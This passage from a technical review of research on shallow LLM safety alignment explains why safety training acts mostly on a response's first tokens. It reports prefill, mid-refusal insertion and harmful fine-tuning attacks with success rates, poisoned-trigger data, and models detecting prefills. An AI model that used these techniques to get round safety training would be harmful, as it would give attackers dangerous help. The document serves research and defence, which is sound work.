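Young lists several limits, and three matter most here. First, the analysis assumes that the harm function is fixed and known. Real training relies on a reward model, whose scores may depend mostly on the opening words, giving it a short horizon of its own, or whose errors may produce a spurious signal at later tokens.

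The theorem also describes where in a response training pushes the model, not how the model behaves. A base model may already be safe at a later position without any push, or may stay harmful despite one.

Because all positions share the same weights, the divergence at later positions can be nonzero even where the gradient is zero. Young calls this divergence incidental and proves that it has no correlation with harm beyond the horizon. This follows directly from the definition of an exact horizon, beyond which nothing correlates with harm. The proof doesn't show that incidental changes are irrelevant to safety when the horizon is only approximate.

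Young reports no experiment but proposes one. At each position of a harmful answer, researchers would measure the divergence between the aligned and base models and the probability that each model starts to refuse. With shared weights, the theory predicts that at late positions the two models' distributions will differ but their chances of refusing will be about equal.

A result from Bach and colleagues seems to go against this prediction. During generation with an aligned Llama 3.1 8B, they lowered each token's score in proportion to how much more the base model favored it than the aligned model did. In effect, this exaggerates the changes alignment had already made. With the first four tokens of a harmful answer prefilled, the attack success rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. The intervention could act only from the fifth token on, so alignment must have made some change toward safety there.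 Still, the fifth token is early, and the test provides little evidence about tokens as late as the fiftieth.

### Refusals that write themselves

Lyu and colleagues begin with the base model's tendency to continue a response the way it started, which they call autoregressive consistency. They make the strong formal assumption that, for any small $\varepsilon$, there is some position $t_c$ after which the base model gives each actual next token a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$, in both refusals and harmful answers.

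The rest follows from how a softmax turns raw scores (logits) into probabilities. If a token has probability $p$, raising its logit raises its probability at the rate $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.5$ that is 0.25, and at $p = 0.99$ it is about 0.01. A near-certain prediction hardly responds to a change in the logits, and so hardly responds to a change in the parameters behind them. Lyu and colleagues prove this for the whole vocabulary. If $A$ is the matrix of all these rates, then

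$$\|A\|_F^2 \;\le\; 1 - p^2 \;<\; 2\varepsilon,$$

where $\|A\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. If $C$ bounds how strongly the parameters can move the logits, the gradient of the probabilities at any late position is at most $C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$.

The gradients of supervised fine-tuning and DPO are sums of such terms, so late predictions contribute little to them as well. The first update therefore leaves those predictions nearly certain, so they contribute little to the second update too, and the same argument applies to each later step. The proof holds only if the learning rate is low enough for the number of steps, so it doesn't cover training that moves the model further than that limit allows.

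The probabilities Lyu and colleagues measured in base Llama models levelled off at around 0.5, far from certainty. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the bound on $\|A\|_F^2$ becomes 1, which every softmax satisfies, so the theorem rules nothing out. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the measurement supports only a soft version of the assumption, but argue that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would work equally well. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had already remarked in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that language models' output distributions are not near-deterministic, except in extreme cases.

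The later tokens in a response may receive most of the training signal. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on a token's logit is one minus its probability. Qi and colleagues quote a refusal from Llama-2-7B-Chat that is 325 tokens long. If the last 320 tokens have an average probability of 0.5, the pushes on them add up to 160, while the pushes on the first five add up to at most 5.

The weaker version of the claim can still hold, because training on later tokens may have little effect on when the model refuses. An update at token 200 mostly favors one wording of a refusal over another. These wordings vary between examples, so their effects probably cancel to some degree, whereas "I cannot" appears in nearly every example. The model may therefore learn a good deal from later tokens about how to phrase refusals, but very little about when to refuse.

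A second gap is that supervised safety training trains only on refusals, so the theorem covers only the later tokens of refusals. It doesn't cover what the model would do after a harmful beginning, and the lack of training examples is enough to explain that behavior. Lyu and colleagues' argument adds most for DPO, whose training data does include harmful answers. If the model gives the next harmful word a probability of 0.95, DPO's push against that word is proportional to only 0.05.

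The closest thing to a direct test comes from undoing safety training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned model on 100 harmful answers and recorded the size of the gradient at each token position. It was much larger at the first few tokens, where the aligned model gave a compliant opening a low probability, than at later tokens, which were easy to predict from the preceding ones. The share of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. This pattern is expected if a model learns little from predictable tokens. But the gradients were measured while safety training was being undone, and none of the four explanations comes with the same measurement for safety training itself.

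### Does the signal decay with position?

Bach and colleagues make the broadest claim, that early tokens get stronger gradients in all autoregressive training. They give two reasons. First, later tokens depend on longer contexts, so their gradients pass through more complex attention computations, which dilute them. Second, early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only to its own.

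The first reason is less convincing for a transformer than for an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time. In a transformer, the loss at token 200 reaches the parameters through the same number of layers as the loss at token 2. Long contexts could still weaken the gradient somewhat, but that would need measuring. Bach and colleagues define the quantity to measure, the size of the gradient at each position, but report no values.

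The second reason is true but limited. Computations at early positions feed into later predictions and receive gradient from them, but that gradient trains the early positions to supply useful context for later words. It doesn't particularly change which words the model predicts at the early positions, and the model uses the same parameters at every position.

Their evidence is a count of what they call base-favored tokens, those to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. After harmful prefixes there were about 45 of them at the first positions and 35 from the fifteenth on, compared with 30 and 25 on benign text. They interpret these tokens as places where safety training remained incomplete. But probabilities sum to one, so whenever training makes some token more likely it must make others less likely, and those others are then base-favored by definition.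 A high count can just as well mean that training changed a lot. It would be odd otherwise for the count to be highest at the start, where everyone agrees that safety training did most of its work. (The two models in this comparison also came from different releases, Llama 3.1 for the base and Llama 3 for the aligned model.)

Two other results are hard to reconcile with decay by position. Qi and colleagues trained refusals up to 100 tokens deep with the ordinary loss. *ShallowDefend* found that safety training had made the most difference around the model's explicit decision, well after the first tokens, and that overwriting this decision changed the safety of the reply accordingly, in either direction. Training seems to have acted where the model made its decision, which fits Young's analysis much better than a signal that fades with distance.

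Decay with position therefore has the weakest support of the four explanations. The first three can all be true, but they differ on the important question of whether the objective itself would ever favor recovery.

### A two-token example

An invented example can separate the effect of the training objective from the effect of sampling. Suppose a model answers a harmful request by making two choices. The base model first either complies, with probability 0.8, or refuses. If it complies, it then either continues harmfully, with probability 0.95, or turns back. The response counts as harmful only if the model complies and then continues. Each choice has its own logit, so training can change one without changing the other.

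The base model's expected harm is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. By Young's formula, the on-policy gradient of expected harm is

- 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.152 for the first choice
- 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.038 for the second choice.

In the second line, 0.8 is how often the model reaches the second choice, and 0.95 × 0.05 is the covariance once it is there. So at first, training teaches the model to turn back, but a quarter as strongly as it teaches the model to refuse.

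If the probability of compliance falls to 0.001, the gradient on the second choice is 0.001 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.00005, which is 800 times smaller than before. In 10,000 sampled responses, about ten would open with compliance, and there is a 60% chance that all ten would go on to cause harm, leaving no examples of recovery to train on.

The optimum of the objective is a separate question. Young's standard objective is $\lambda$ times expected harm plus the KL divergence from the base model, and its exact minimum, if nothing restricts the model's probabilities, has a simple form:

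$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(-\lambda\, \mathrm{Harm}(y)\big).$$

Each response's weight is its base probability, multiplied by $e^{-\lambda}$ if the response is harmful. With $\lambda = 5$, that factor is about 0.0067. Refusal has a weight of 0.2, compliance followed by turning back has 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and compliance followed by harm has 0.76 × 0.0067 = 0.0051. After compliance, the probability of a harmful continuation is therefore 0.0051 / (0.04 + 0.0051), or about 11%, compared with 95% in the base model.

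The table compares this optimum with the best that training could do by changing the first choice alone.

| | Base model | Best with only the first choice changed | Exact optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 80% | 3.3% | 18.4% |
| Continues harmfully after complying | 95% | 95% | 11.3% |
| Harmful responses overall | 76% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Objective (lower is better) | 3.80 | 1.58 | 1.41 |

So the standard objective favors recovery here, and strongly at the second choice. Along the harmful path, the optimal model's divergence from the base model would be about 0.9 at the first choice and 2.3 at the second. Researchers have measured the opposite pattern in real models. Young's result that divergence follows harm information depends on a small $\lambda$, and "standard objectives can't produce deep alignment" is too strong as a general claim.

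However, the objective favors recovery only slightly overall, because changing the first choice alone achieves 93% of the possible improvement. A training run that stops there would look successful on any test that lets the model write its own opening, even though a prefilled "Sure" would still lead to harm 95% of the time.

The rarity of compliance doesn't change the optimum, because the KL penalty on the second choice also counts only when the model reaches that choice. The incentive to change and the penalty for changing therefore shrink by the same factor. Rarity only slows learning, but a factor of 800 can easily mean that training ends before the model learns the optimal second choice.

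This objective alone would not reduce the probability of a compliant opening to 0.001. Even with an enormous $\lambda$, the optimal model would start to comply about 17% of the time, because a response that starts to comply and then refuses does no harm. Real aligned models must have learned from something else to open nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal. Supervised examples of refusals are the obvious candidate, but they could also have learned it from a reward model that gives higher scores to responses that refuse from the first word. If the supervised examples come first, as they usually do, reinforcement learning starts with hardly any compliant openings to learn from.

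The result reverses if the harm function treats compliance as fully harmful whatever comes next, because the first choice already reveals the dangerous fact. The probabilities of both compliant responses then shrink by the same factor, so at the exact optimum the model still continues 95% of the time. This is a true harm horizon, and more sampling would not teach the model to turn back, because turning back no longer reduces the harm score.

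One can tell the two cases apart by starting the model from the compliant opening and measuring the gradient. In the original example, the gradient returns to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so the problem was that the model rarely produced that opening in training. With the changed harm function, the gradient stays at zero, so the problem is the objective. Most prefills that attackers use resemble the original example. For example, "Sure, here is a detailed guide" contains nothing dangerous, and the harm still depends on what follows.

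Even if a model often produces harmful openings during training, it may not learn to turn back from them. Razin and colleagues proved that the expected gradient for a prompt is small whenever the reward barely varies across the model's responses, even if the average reward is poor. This also applies to a prompt followed by a harmful opening, since the two together can be treated as a longer prompt. If the model turns back from that opening only once in a thousand tries, the gradient is about 0.001 even when every response starts with it.

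Supervised examples don't have this weakness. *Planning to Learn* (2026) explains that exact policy gradient weights an example by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the right answer, while the supervised loss weights it by $1-p$. In the two-token example, turning back has $p = 0.05$, so one demonstration of it gives a gradient of 0.95. That is 20 times the on-policy gradient from the same prefix, and 20,000 times the average on-policy gradient once compliance has become rare. Similarly, Razin and colleagues found in practice that, on some datasets, brief supervised training on 1% of the inputs was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

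In their experiments with recovery data, Qi and colleagues started the model after harmful prefixes that it would almost never write, and they also supplied the exact text to produce next. Their success shows that ordinary training can affect later tokens, but not how much of the gain came from training after those prefixes and how much from the stronger signal that the exact text provides. A cleaner test would keep the harm-based reward and change only where the sampled responses begin.

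## What fails when a response gets past its first tokens

As the two-token example showed, a model can look safe in tests where it writes its own opening, yet still produce harmful text after a compliant opening. A prefill tests for this directly by starting the model from a prefix that safety training seldom reached, so the continuation shows whether training had any effect there. Prefilling is also a practical attack because it needs no skill beyond running the model with a few words already in place.

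### Prefill attacks on older and newer models

Qi and colleagues ran this test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the same harmful answers as for their divergence curve. They gave the model a harmful request and the first few tokens of the answer, and let it continue. The attack success rate rose from 0 to 42.1% with 5 prefilled tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20, and 57.0% with 40, so most of the effect came from the first five tokens.

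Some of the remaining 43% of attacks probably failed because the model wrote a poor answer, not because it recovered. Even base Llama-2 gave harmful answers to only 68.6% of the same requests when it wrote freely.

Attackers can also get a compliant opening without writing it themselves. They can add text to the request that makes such an opening more likely, or sample many responses under varied settings until one has such an opening. On the same benchmark, the first approach succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat in 36.5% of cases and the second in 54.9%. Qi and colleagues attribute both to the same weakness. Repeated sampling can produce even a rare opening. One with a probability of 1% has a 69% chance of appearing at least once in 115 tries, and one with a probability of 0.1% has an 11% chance.

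The Llama-2 results are now mainly of historical interest. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 newer open-weight models from six providers. Their main benchmark has 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried 115 prefills for each request and counted an attack as successful only if two judge models both rated the answer strongly helpful to the attacker. The judges did not see the prefill, so the prefill alone could not raise the score.

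An attacker who could try all 115 prefills succeeded on nearly 100% of the requests against almost every model. Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most resistant of the six large models compared, still complied with 75%. As a control, the researchers sent each request 115 times without a prefill. Most of the large models were then much safer, although DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests.

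With 115 tries per request, an attacker would succeed on 99.7% of requests even if each prefill worked only 5% of the time, independently of the others. Struppek and colleagues also report a stricter measure, which allows five tries with the kind of prefill that works best on each model. By that measure, success rates were between 74% and somewhat over 90% for five of the six large models, and about a third for Qwen3-Next Thinking. A few tries are therefore usually enough, but the near-100% figures aren't comparable with the 57% for Llama-2, which came from one prefill per request.

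Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family, and in one family they were more vulnerable. Struppek and colleagues suggest that training data and alignment matter more than size. This fits the explanations in the previous section, since a larger model trained on the same data still gets no examples of responses that start to comply and then refuse.

Some reasoning models resisted these attacks better. These models write a chain of thought before the answer, so an attacker can prefill either part. When the researchers prefilled the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the attack succeeded on 25% of the requests, because the model usually went on to explain why it should refuse. When they made it skip the reasoning, the attack succeeded on at least 99%. The model's resistance seems to have depended on reasoning before it answered.

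Most of the other reasoning models produced the harmful content in their reasoning, then often refused in the final answer. The study counts these cases as successful attacks because the reasoning already contained detailed instructions and anyone running the model can read it. The models that refused did recover in a sense, and a company that shows users only the final answer might reasonably count these cases differently.

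Skipping the reasoning can also make the model's answers less useful to an attacker. GPT-OSS-120B normally solves 96.2% of a standard set of math problems, but its score fell by 10 to 54 percentage points under nearly all of the prefills that skipped its reasoning. This drop may not matter for harmful requests that mainly require factual knowledge, as most of those in the benchmark did. The researchers did not test highly technical requests or check whether the harmful answers were correct, so the success rates are weaker evidence of how much a capable attacker would gain.

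### Harmful text after a long refusal

If safety depends on the opening, starting every response to a harmful request with a refusal might be enough to protect a model. Lyu and colleagues tested this by cutting off a written refusal at a random point, adding the beginning of a harmful answer, and letting the model continue. Most of the cuts come well after the opening. In a refusal of 325 tokens, like the one Qi and colleagues quote, only about 3% of random cuts would fall within the first ten tokens.

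The test model was a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat that had received some further ordinary safety training. With 25 tokens of harmful text after the refusal, the model produced a harmful response in 76.6% of cases, and with 100 tokens, in 85.8%. When the same amounts of harmful text came at the start of the response, the rates were 75.3% and 84.3%, so the refusal had given no protection. These rates are higher than Qi and colleagues found for the original model, so only the comparison within the experiment is reliable. Inserting harmful text after a refusal also worked more than 75% of the time on the original Llama-2-7B-Chat and on Gemma-2-9B.

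This qualifies the earlier result that a five-word refusal makes even a base model refuse. The model continues a refusal if nothing interrupts it, but a short stretch of harmful text is enough to make it continue the harmful text instead. The most recent text seems to matter more than how the response began.

"A few tokens deep" is therefore a slightly misleading description of the weakness. Distance from the start matters because a model's first few words usually determine whether it refuses or complies, and training has changed that outcome. After an inserted harmful passage, the model can again either refuse or comply, but at a point where training has had little effect. Young's analysis is consistent with this, because it ties the gradient to how uncertain it still is whether the response will be harmful, rather than to position itself.

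The experiment also shows how a defense can be too narrow. Lyu and colleagues trained another copy of the model to refuse after harmful openings, a form of recovery training covered in a later section. The model learned to do this, but the ability was partly limited to the area near the start of a response. After the training, prefills succeeded in 3.8% to 20.9% of cases, depending on their length, but insertions still succeeded in 18.4% to 34.3%.

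Insertion adds little as an attack, because anyone who can insert text in the middle of a response can also put it at the beginning. It is more useful as a test, since a defense that checks only the first few tokens would pass a prefill test but fail this one.

### Undoing alignment through the first tokens

Fine-tuning attacks change the model so that it starts to comply by itself, so the attacker doesn't need to put any text into the response. As the previous section reported, only six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Each batch held 64 examples, so the model had seen each example about four times.

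The speed fits the large gradients that Qi and colleagues measured at the first few tokens. The loss was also larger there, so the model has little left to learn once those tokens have changed. For example, if the aligned model gives a compliant first token a probability of 0.001, the loss at that token is 6.9, while a later token with a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, provide a formula for how a small update changes $S$, the probability that the model's response is safe. For one prompt it is, to first order,

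$$\Delta S \approx \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[P_t(1-P_t)\,(a_t - b_t)\cdot \Delta z_t\Big].$$

Here $P_t$ is the probability that the model will finish safely from the prefix $y_{<t}$, and $\Delta z_t$ is the change in the logits after that prefix. The vector $a_t$ is the next-token distribution among responses that end safely, and $b_t$ is the distribution among those that don't. An update has a large effect if the outcome is still uncertain and the update favors tokens typical of one group over those typical of the other.

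Huang and colleagues say that early tokens matter more because short prefixes are more probable than long ones. Individual short prefixes are more probable, but there are far more long ones, and the probabilities of all prefixes of a given length add up to one, so later positions as a whole are not discounted. The factor $P_t(1-P_t)$ is a better explanation, since whether a response will be safe is usually most uncertain near its start.

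The same factor roughly fits the course of the attack. $P(1-P)$ at the start is about 0.015 when 1.5% of responses are harmful and about 0.17 when 22.4% are, so the same change in the logits should have nearly 12 times the effect at the higher rate. In Qi and colleagues' run, the first two steps raised the harmful share by 21 percentage points and the next two by 54. The fit can only be rough, because these rates average over many requests with different starting probabilities.

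Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety as well. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 23.4% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning on summaries of conversations, and to 15.4% after training to write database queries. Qi and colleagues suggest that the learning signal at early tokens may also contribute here.

If the damage happens mainly at the first tokens, holding those tokens in place during fine-tuning should prevent much of it. Qi and colleagues designed a loss that does this:

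$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log \sigma\big(\beta_t \log r_t\big), \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The ratio $r_t$ shows how far fine-tuning has raised or lowered a token's probability from its value in the original aligned model. In the notation of the first section, each token's credit is

$$c_t = \frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\beta_t}}.$$

When fine-tuning starts, $r_t$ is 1 and the credit is also 1, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. As the token becomes more likely, the credit shrinks, and a larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink faster. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth, and 0.1 for all later ones. If a token has become ten times as likely, its credit is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four, and 0.89 after that.

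This constraint mainly affects openings that were very unlikely under the aligned model. A word with a probability of 0.001 can become ten times as likely and still be rare, but by then its credit at positions two to five is almost zero. A word that starts at 0.5 can at most double in probability, so its credit stays at 0.4 or above. Many harmless tasks only need changes to words that were already likely, which may be why the constraint interferes with them so little.

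The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The rates of harmful answers for the poisoned data are for requests that contain the trigger.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers, ordinary loss | Harmful answers, constrained loss | Task score, ordinary loss | Task score, constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | | |
| Examples of absolute obedience | 79.5% | 8.1% | | |
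| Poisoned data with a hidden trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | | |
| Conversation summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Grade-school math | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The constraint reduced usefulness only slightly, except in math. The model had started at 25.5 in math, so the constraint removed about a quarter of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning. For Gemma-7B, the constraint did not lower the math score (63.6, compared with 63.3 under the ordinary loss), and it reduced harmful answers after training on the harmful examples from 81.6% to 1.9%.

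A constraint concentrated on the first five tokens can preserve much of a model's measured safety, which is good evidence that the safety depended on those tokens. But the constraint doesn't extend alignment further into the response, because the loss leaves the model almost free to learn harmful text from the sixth token on. These rates come from responses that the model began itself, and someone who prefills the opening would skip the tokens that the constraint protects.

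The constraint also works only if whoever runs the training applies it. A company that fine-tunes its models for customers could use this loss on every job, but someone who has downloaded the weights can train with the ordinary loss instead.

### Who can write into a response

Prefilling a response requires control over the text the model continues from. People using a chat website normally don't have that control, but developers who call the model through an API may, if the company allows it.

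Anthropic used to offer prefilling, in which a developer ended the list of messages with a partial reply from the assistant and the model continued from its last word. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* recommended prefilling for skipping introductions, enforcing an output format and keeping a character consistent in role-play. It was not available with extended thinking.

Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026, was the first Claude model without prefill support, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June, and Haiku 5.5, released in October, also reject prefills. On these models, a request that ends with a partial assistant message returns an error.

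Anthropic's current reference page, *Create a Message*, lists a narrow exception. If one model refuses partway through a response, the developer can pass the text written so far to a fallback model, which may continue it. The developer needs a code from the refused request, and the text has to match what the first model wrote, so an outsider can't use this exception to supply their own opening.

Removing prefills does not stop developers from inventing earlier assistant replies. By default, the interface does not store the conversation between requests, so the developer sends the whole history each time, including the assistant's replies. A made-up reply can also steer a model, though the model then starts a new response and has another chance to refuse. Anthropic has restricted some editing of the history. Claude Fable 5.2 rejects a request that changes an earlier message but keeps a block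 of the model's reasoning from a later turn.

The developer of an open-weight model can't stop whoever runs it from starting its response with any text they choose or switching off any filters that came with it. The only protection that stays with the weights is what training has put into them.

Someone could still get harmful answers from a model that resisted every prefill by changing its weights. Struppek and colleagues also tested versions of three models that other people had modified this way to remove their refusals. These versions gave harmful answers to between 78.2% and 98.3% of the requests, roughly the same as prefills achieved when the attacker could try all of them. Better resistance to prefills would still help, because it would remove one of the easiest methods and leave those that require more work or a modified copy of the model.

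### Models that recognize a prefill

Researchers also use prefills to study behavior that a model rarely starts by itself. They might write the first half of a sabotage attempt and see whether the model continues it. To infer what the model would do if it had started the attempt itself, they have to assume that it treats the prefill as its own writing. Two papers from 2026 show that this assumption can fail.

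*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the entropy of models' next-token predictions. Entropy is near zero when one token is almost sure to come next and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The paper tested five chat models on the same set of answers, some written by each model. Every model had the lowest entropy on its own text. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B did not show this pattern, so in that model the effect came from the later training.

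They then kept the prefill the same and changed only the prompt. For example, they started the response with "Haggis is" after a prompt asking for a description of haggis and after one asking the model to think of a food. The model would have written those words anyway after the first prompt, but after the second it would probably have named another food. In all eight topics they tried, the chat model was less certain about the rest of its response after the open-ended prompt. The base model showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that the vaguer question alone doesn't explain the chat model's uncertainty.

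Llama-3.1-70B could also report a prefill when asked. In five topics where short prefills reliably triggered detection, it assigned the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. The researchers then replaced its stored representation of the open-ended prompt with that of the specific one, without changing the response. The probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. The model apparently compares the text with what it had planned from the prompt.

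In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models. They asked about harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters, because a model may reject harmful text without noticing that someone else wrote it. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings, then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn.

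When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged its own text. With the most helpful instructions, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. But models hardly ever mentioned a prefill unprompted. In a separate test, the researchers just asked 14 models for a continuation, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on replaced text.

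Recognizing a prefill and resisting it were largely separate. When the text was inserted in its reasoning, Opus 4.5 went back to its own preference in 48.6% of cases, often without identifying the text as foreign. When the text was inserted at the start of the answer, the model more often identified the prefill but still followed it, which happened in 28% of cases. Detection depended mostly on writing style, and resistance on whether the text contradicted the model's preference.

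Wang and colleagues also found that apparent recognition can rest on superficial clues. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in the messages, and removing them changed how often Opus 4.5 denied writing the text. Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all the coding transcripts, including most of its own successful ones. In a test with transcripts of seriously misaligned behavior, Opus 4.5 denied writing 88% of them. The test had no comparison set of misaligned transcripts that Opus 4.5 had written, so some of those denials may reflect the content rather than recognition of who wrote it.

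A model may recognize that it didn't write a prefill. This doesn't distort tests of whether an attacker can get harmful answers with a prefill, because the attacker's text is just as foreign to the model. It can distort tests of whether a model would recover from its own mistake, since the prefill is only a substitute for that mistake. The model may abandon a harmful answer more readily when it didn't write the opening, so a low rate of harmful continuations could make it look safer than it is, while a high rate is harder to attribute to recognition.

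The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat have this limitation in principle, because a version of GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers, but it is probably minor there. G. and Lindsey found almost no difference in entropy between a model's own text and other models' text at around 2 billion parameters, and the largest difference at around 70 billion. The limitation is therefore a greater concern in tests of today's strongest models. Wang and colleagues recommend making prefills more realistic and reporting detection separately from resistance. They found that examples of a model's own writing helped produce prefills that the model detected less often. For questions about recovery, it would be better still to collect the rare responses in which the model itself began to go wrong and restart it from those.

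## Rewarding tokens, segments or whole responses

Prefill attacks work because training on whole responses has almost no effect on some parts of them. One remedy is to judge the parts separately, so that a bad sentence in the middle of a response gets its own penalty. People can make these judgments by marking errors. More often, researchers try to infer them from comparisons of whole responses, but it is less obvious that those comparisons contain the necessary information.

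### The token rewards inside DPO

DPO trains on whole-response comparisons, but Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that it also defines a reward for every token. Suppose that each token earns some reward $r_t$, and that the difference between two responses' totals determines how often raters prefer one to the other. Let $V_t$ be the most that a model could still earn from position $t$ onward, after paying the KL penalty. The model that maximizes reward minus penalty is then

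$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t}{\beta}\right).$$

It raises a token's probability if the token earns reward now or leads to a prefix from which more reward is available. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t.$$

When we sum this over the response, the intermediate values cancel. The value after the last token is zero, so the sum is the total reward minus $V_1$. $V_1$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when raters compare two answers to the same prompt. This leaves exactly the DPO loss, and each term on the left is the reward that DPO assigns to one token.

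These token rewards add up correctly, but they may not identify the mistake, because each one includes a change in value as well as the token's own reward. Suppose a false word has a reward of −1 and $\beta$ is 1. The reference model writes a certain opening phrase 1% of the time and follows it with the false word in 95% of those cases. The value is about −0.01 before the phrase and $\ln(0.05 + 0.95e^{-1})$, or about −0.92, after it. The phrase therefore scores −0.91 and the false word only −0.08. This may be sensible for training, since avoiding the phrase is an easy way to avoid the error, but using the scores to locate the false word would give the wrong answer.

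More preference data would not fix this, because the optimal model depends only on each response's total reward. If raters deducted the point at the final full stop instead of at the false word, every DPO score would stay the same.

There is little direct evidence that DPO locates errors. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, then inserted two errors into a correct summary about a job interview, changing a salary offer from 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management position. The token scores changed mainly at the errors. The researchers present this as a qualitative result and call for larger studies. In another test, they searched for responses with a high total score, keeping several candidates at each step. With five candidates the win rate rose by 10 to 15%, but with more it fell and the summaries became extremely long,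 so the scores also contained errors that a search could exploit.

### One false sentence

In an example with invented numbers, a three-sentence answer about the Moon gives the wrong year in its second sentence. Each true sentence scores +0.5 and each false one −0.5, so the answer scores 0.5 in total. If the model gets each sentence right 60% of the time, its expected score is 0.1 per sentence and 0.3 in total. The table shows the credit each token would receive if the scores and expected scores were exact.

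| Sentence | Whole response | By sentence | By token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon orbits the Earth in 27 days. | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.4 on "27", 0 elsewhere |
| Humans first landed there in 1959. | +0.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 on "1959", 0 elsewhere |
| Its gravity causes the tides. | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.4 on "tides", 0 elsewhere |

With a single reward for the whole response, training makes the wrong year more likely because the answer is better than average overall. This error averages out only over many samples, as in the four-token example. If each sentence gets its own reward, the update to the wrong year has the right sign from the first sample. Rewarding each token is more precise still, if the scores are accurate.

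Small units are harder to score accurately. The answer has about 20 tokens, and nearly all of them should get zero. If a scorer is off by about 0.3 on each token, independently, most of what it gives those tokens is noise, and the total is off by about 1.3. Scoring three sentences with the same error per score gives a total error of about 0.5.

DPO would need a comparison, such as the same answer with 1969 in place of 1959. Training on such a pair may affect more than the year. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, analyzed pairs that differ in a single token. In their simplified model, one DPO step on the preferred response leaves the probabilities of the earlier tokens unchanged, raises the probability of the token that differs, and lowers the probabilities of the tokens after it.

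When the preferred response corrects a year in the rejected one but keeps the later words, the two responses push the probabilities of those words in opposite directions by different amounts. Suppose "gravity" has a probability of 0.9 after the correct year and 0.8 after the wrong one. The preferred response pushes the word up in proportion to 0.1, and the rejected response pushes it down in proportion to 0.2. If both prefixes use much the same parameters, the net effect is downward, so training on the correction makes the true sentence after it less likely.

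Yuan and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with a sentiment task. The probability of the preferred answer rose when the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative". It fell when both answers continued with the word "sentiment", and fell further when they shared a longer ending. So DPO can define a separate reward for each token and still train tokens that had nothing to do with the preference.

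### Asking people where the error is

The most direct way to reward parts of a response separately is to collect labels for those parts. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark errors in long answers to factual questions. They then trained three reward models. One scores parts of sentences for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, another scores whole sentences for incorrect or unverifiable facts, and the third scores the full answer for missing information. PPO training multiplies each score by a weight and adds it to the reward at the last token of the text it covers.

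The choice of units was based on how well annotators agreed. Two people separately labeled each of 300 answers. They seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on which sentences contained one. They also agreed more on these labels than on which of two answers was better. Labeling errors and comparing answers each took about six minutes per question.

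Training on these labels gave better results in all three error categories than supervised fine-tuning or RLHF on whole-answer preferences. But the two RLHF setups used different annotations and also applied rewards at different points in the response, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from better labels and how much from finer-grained rewards.

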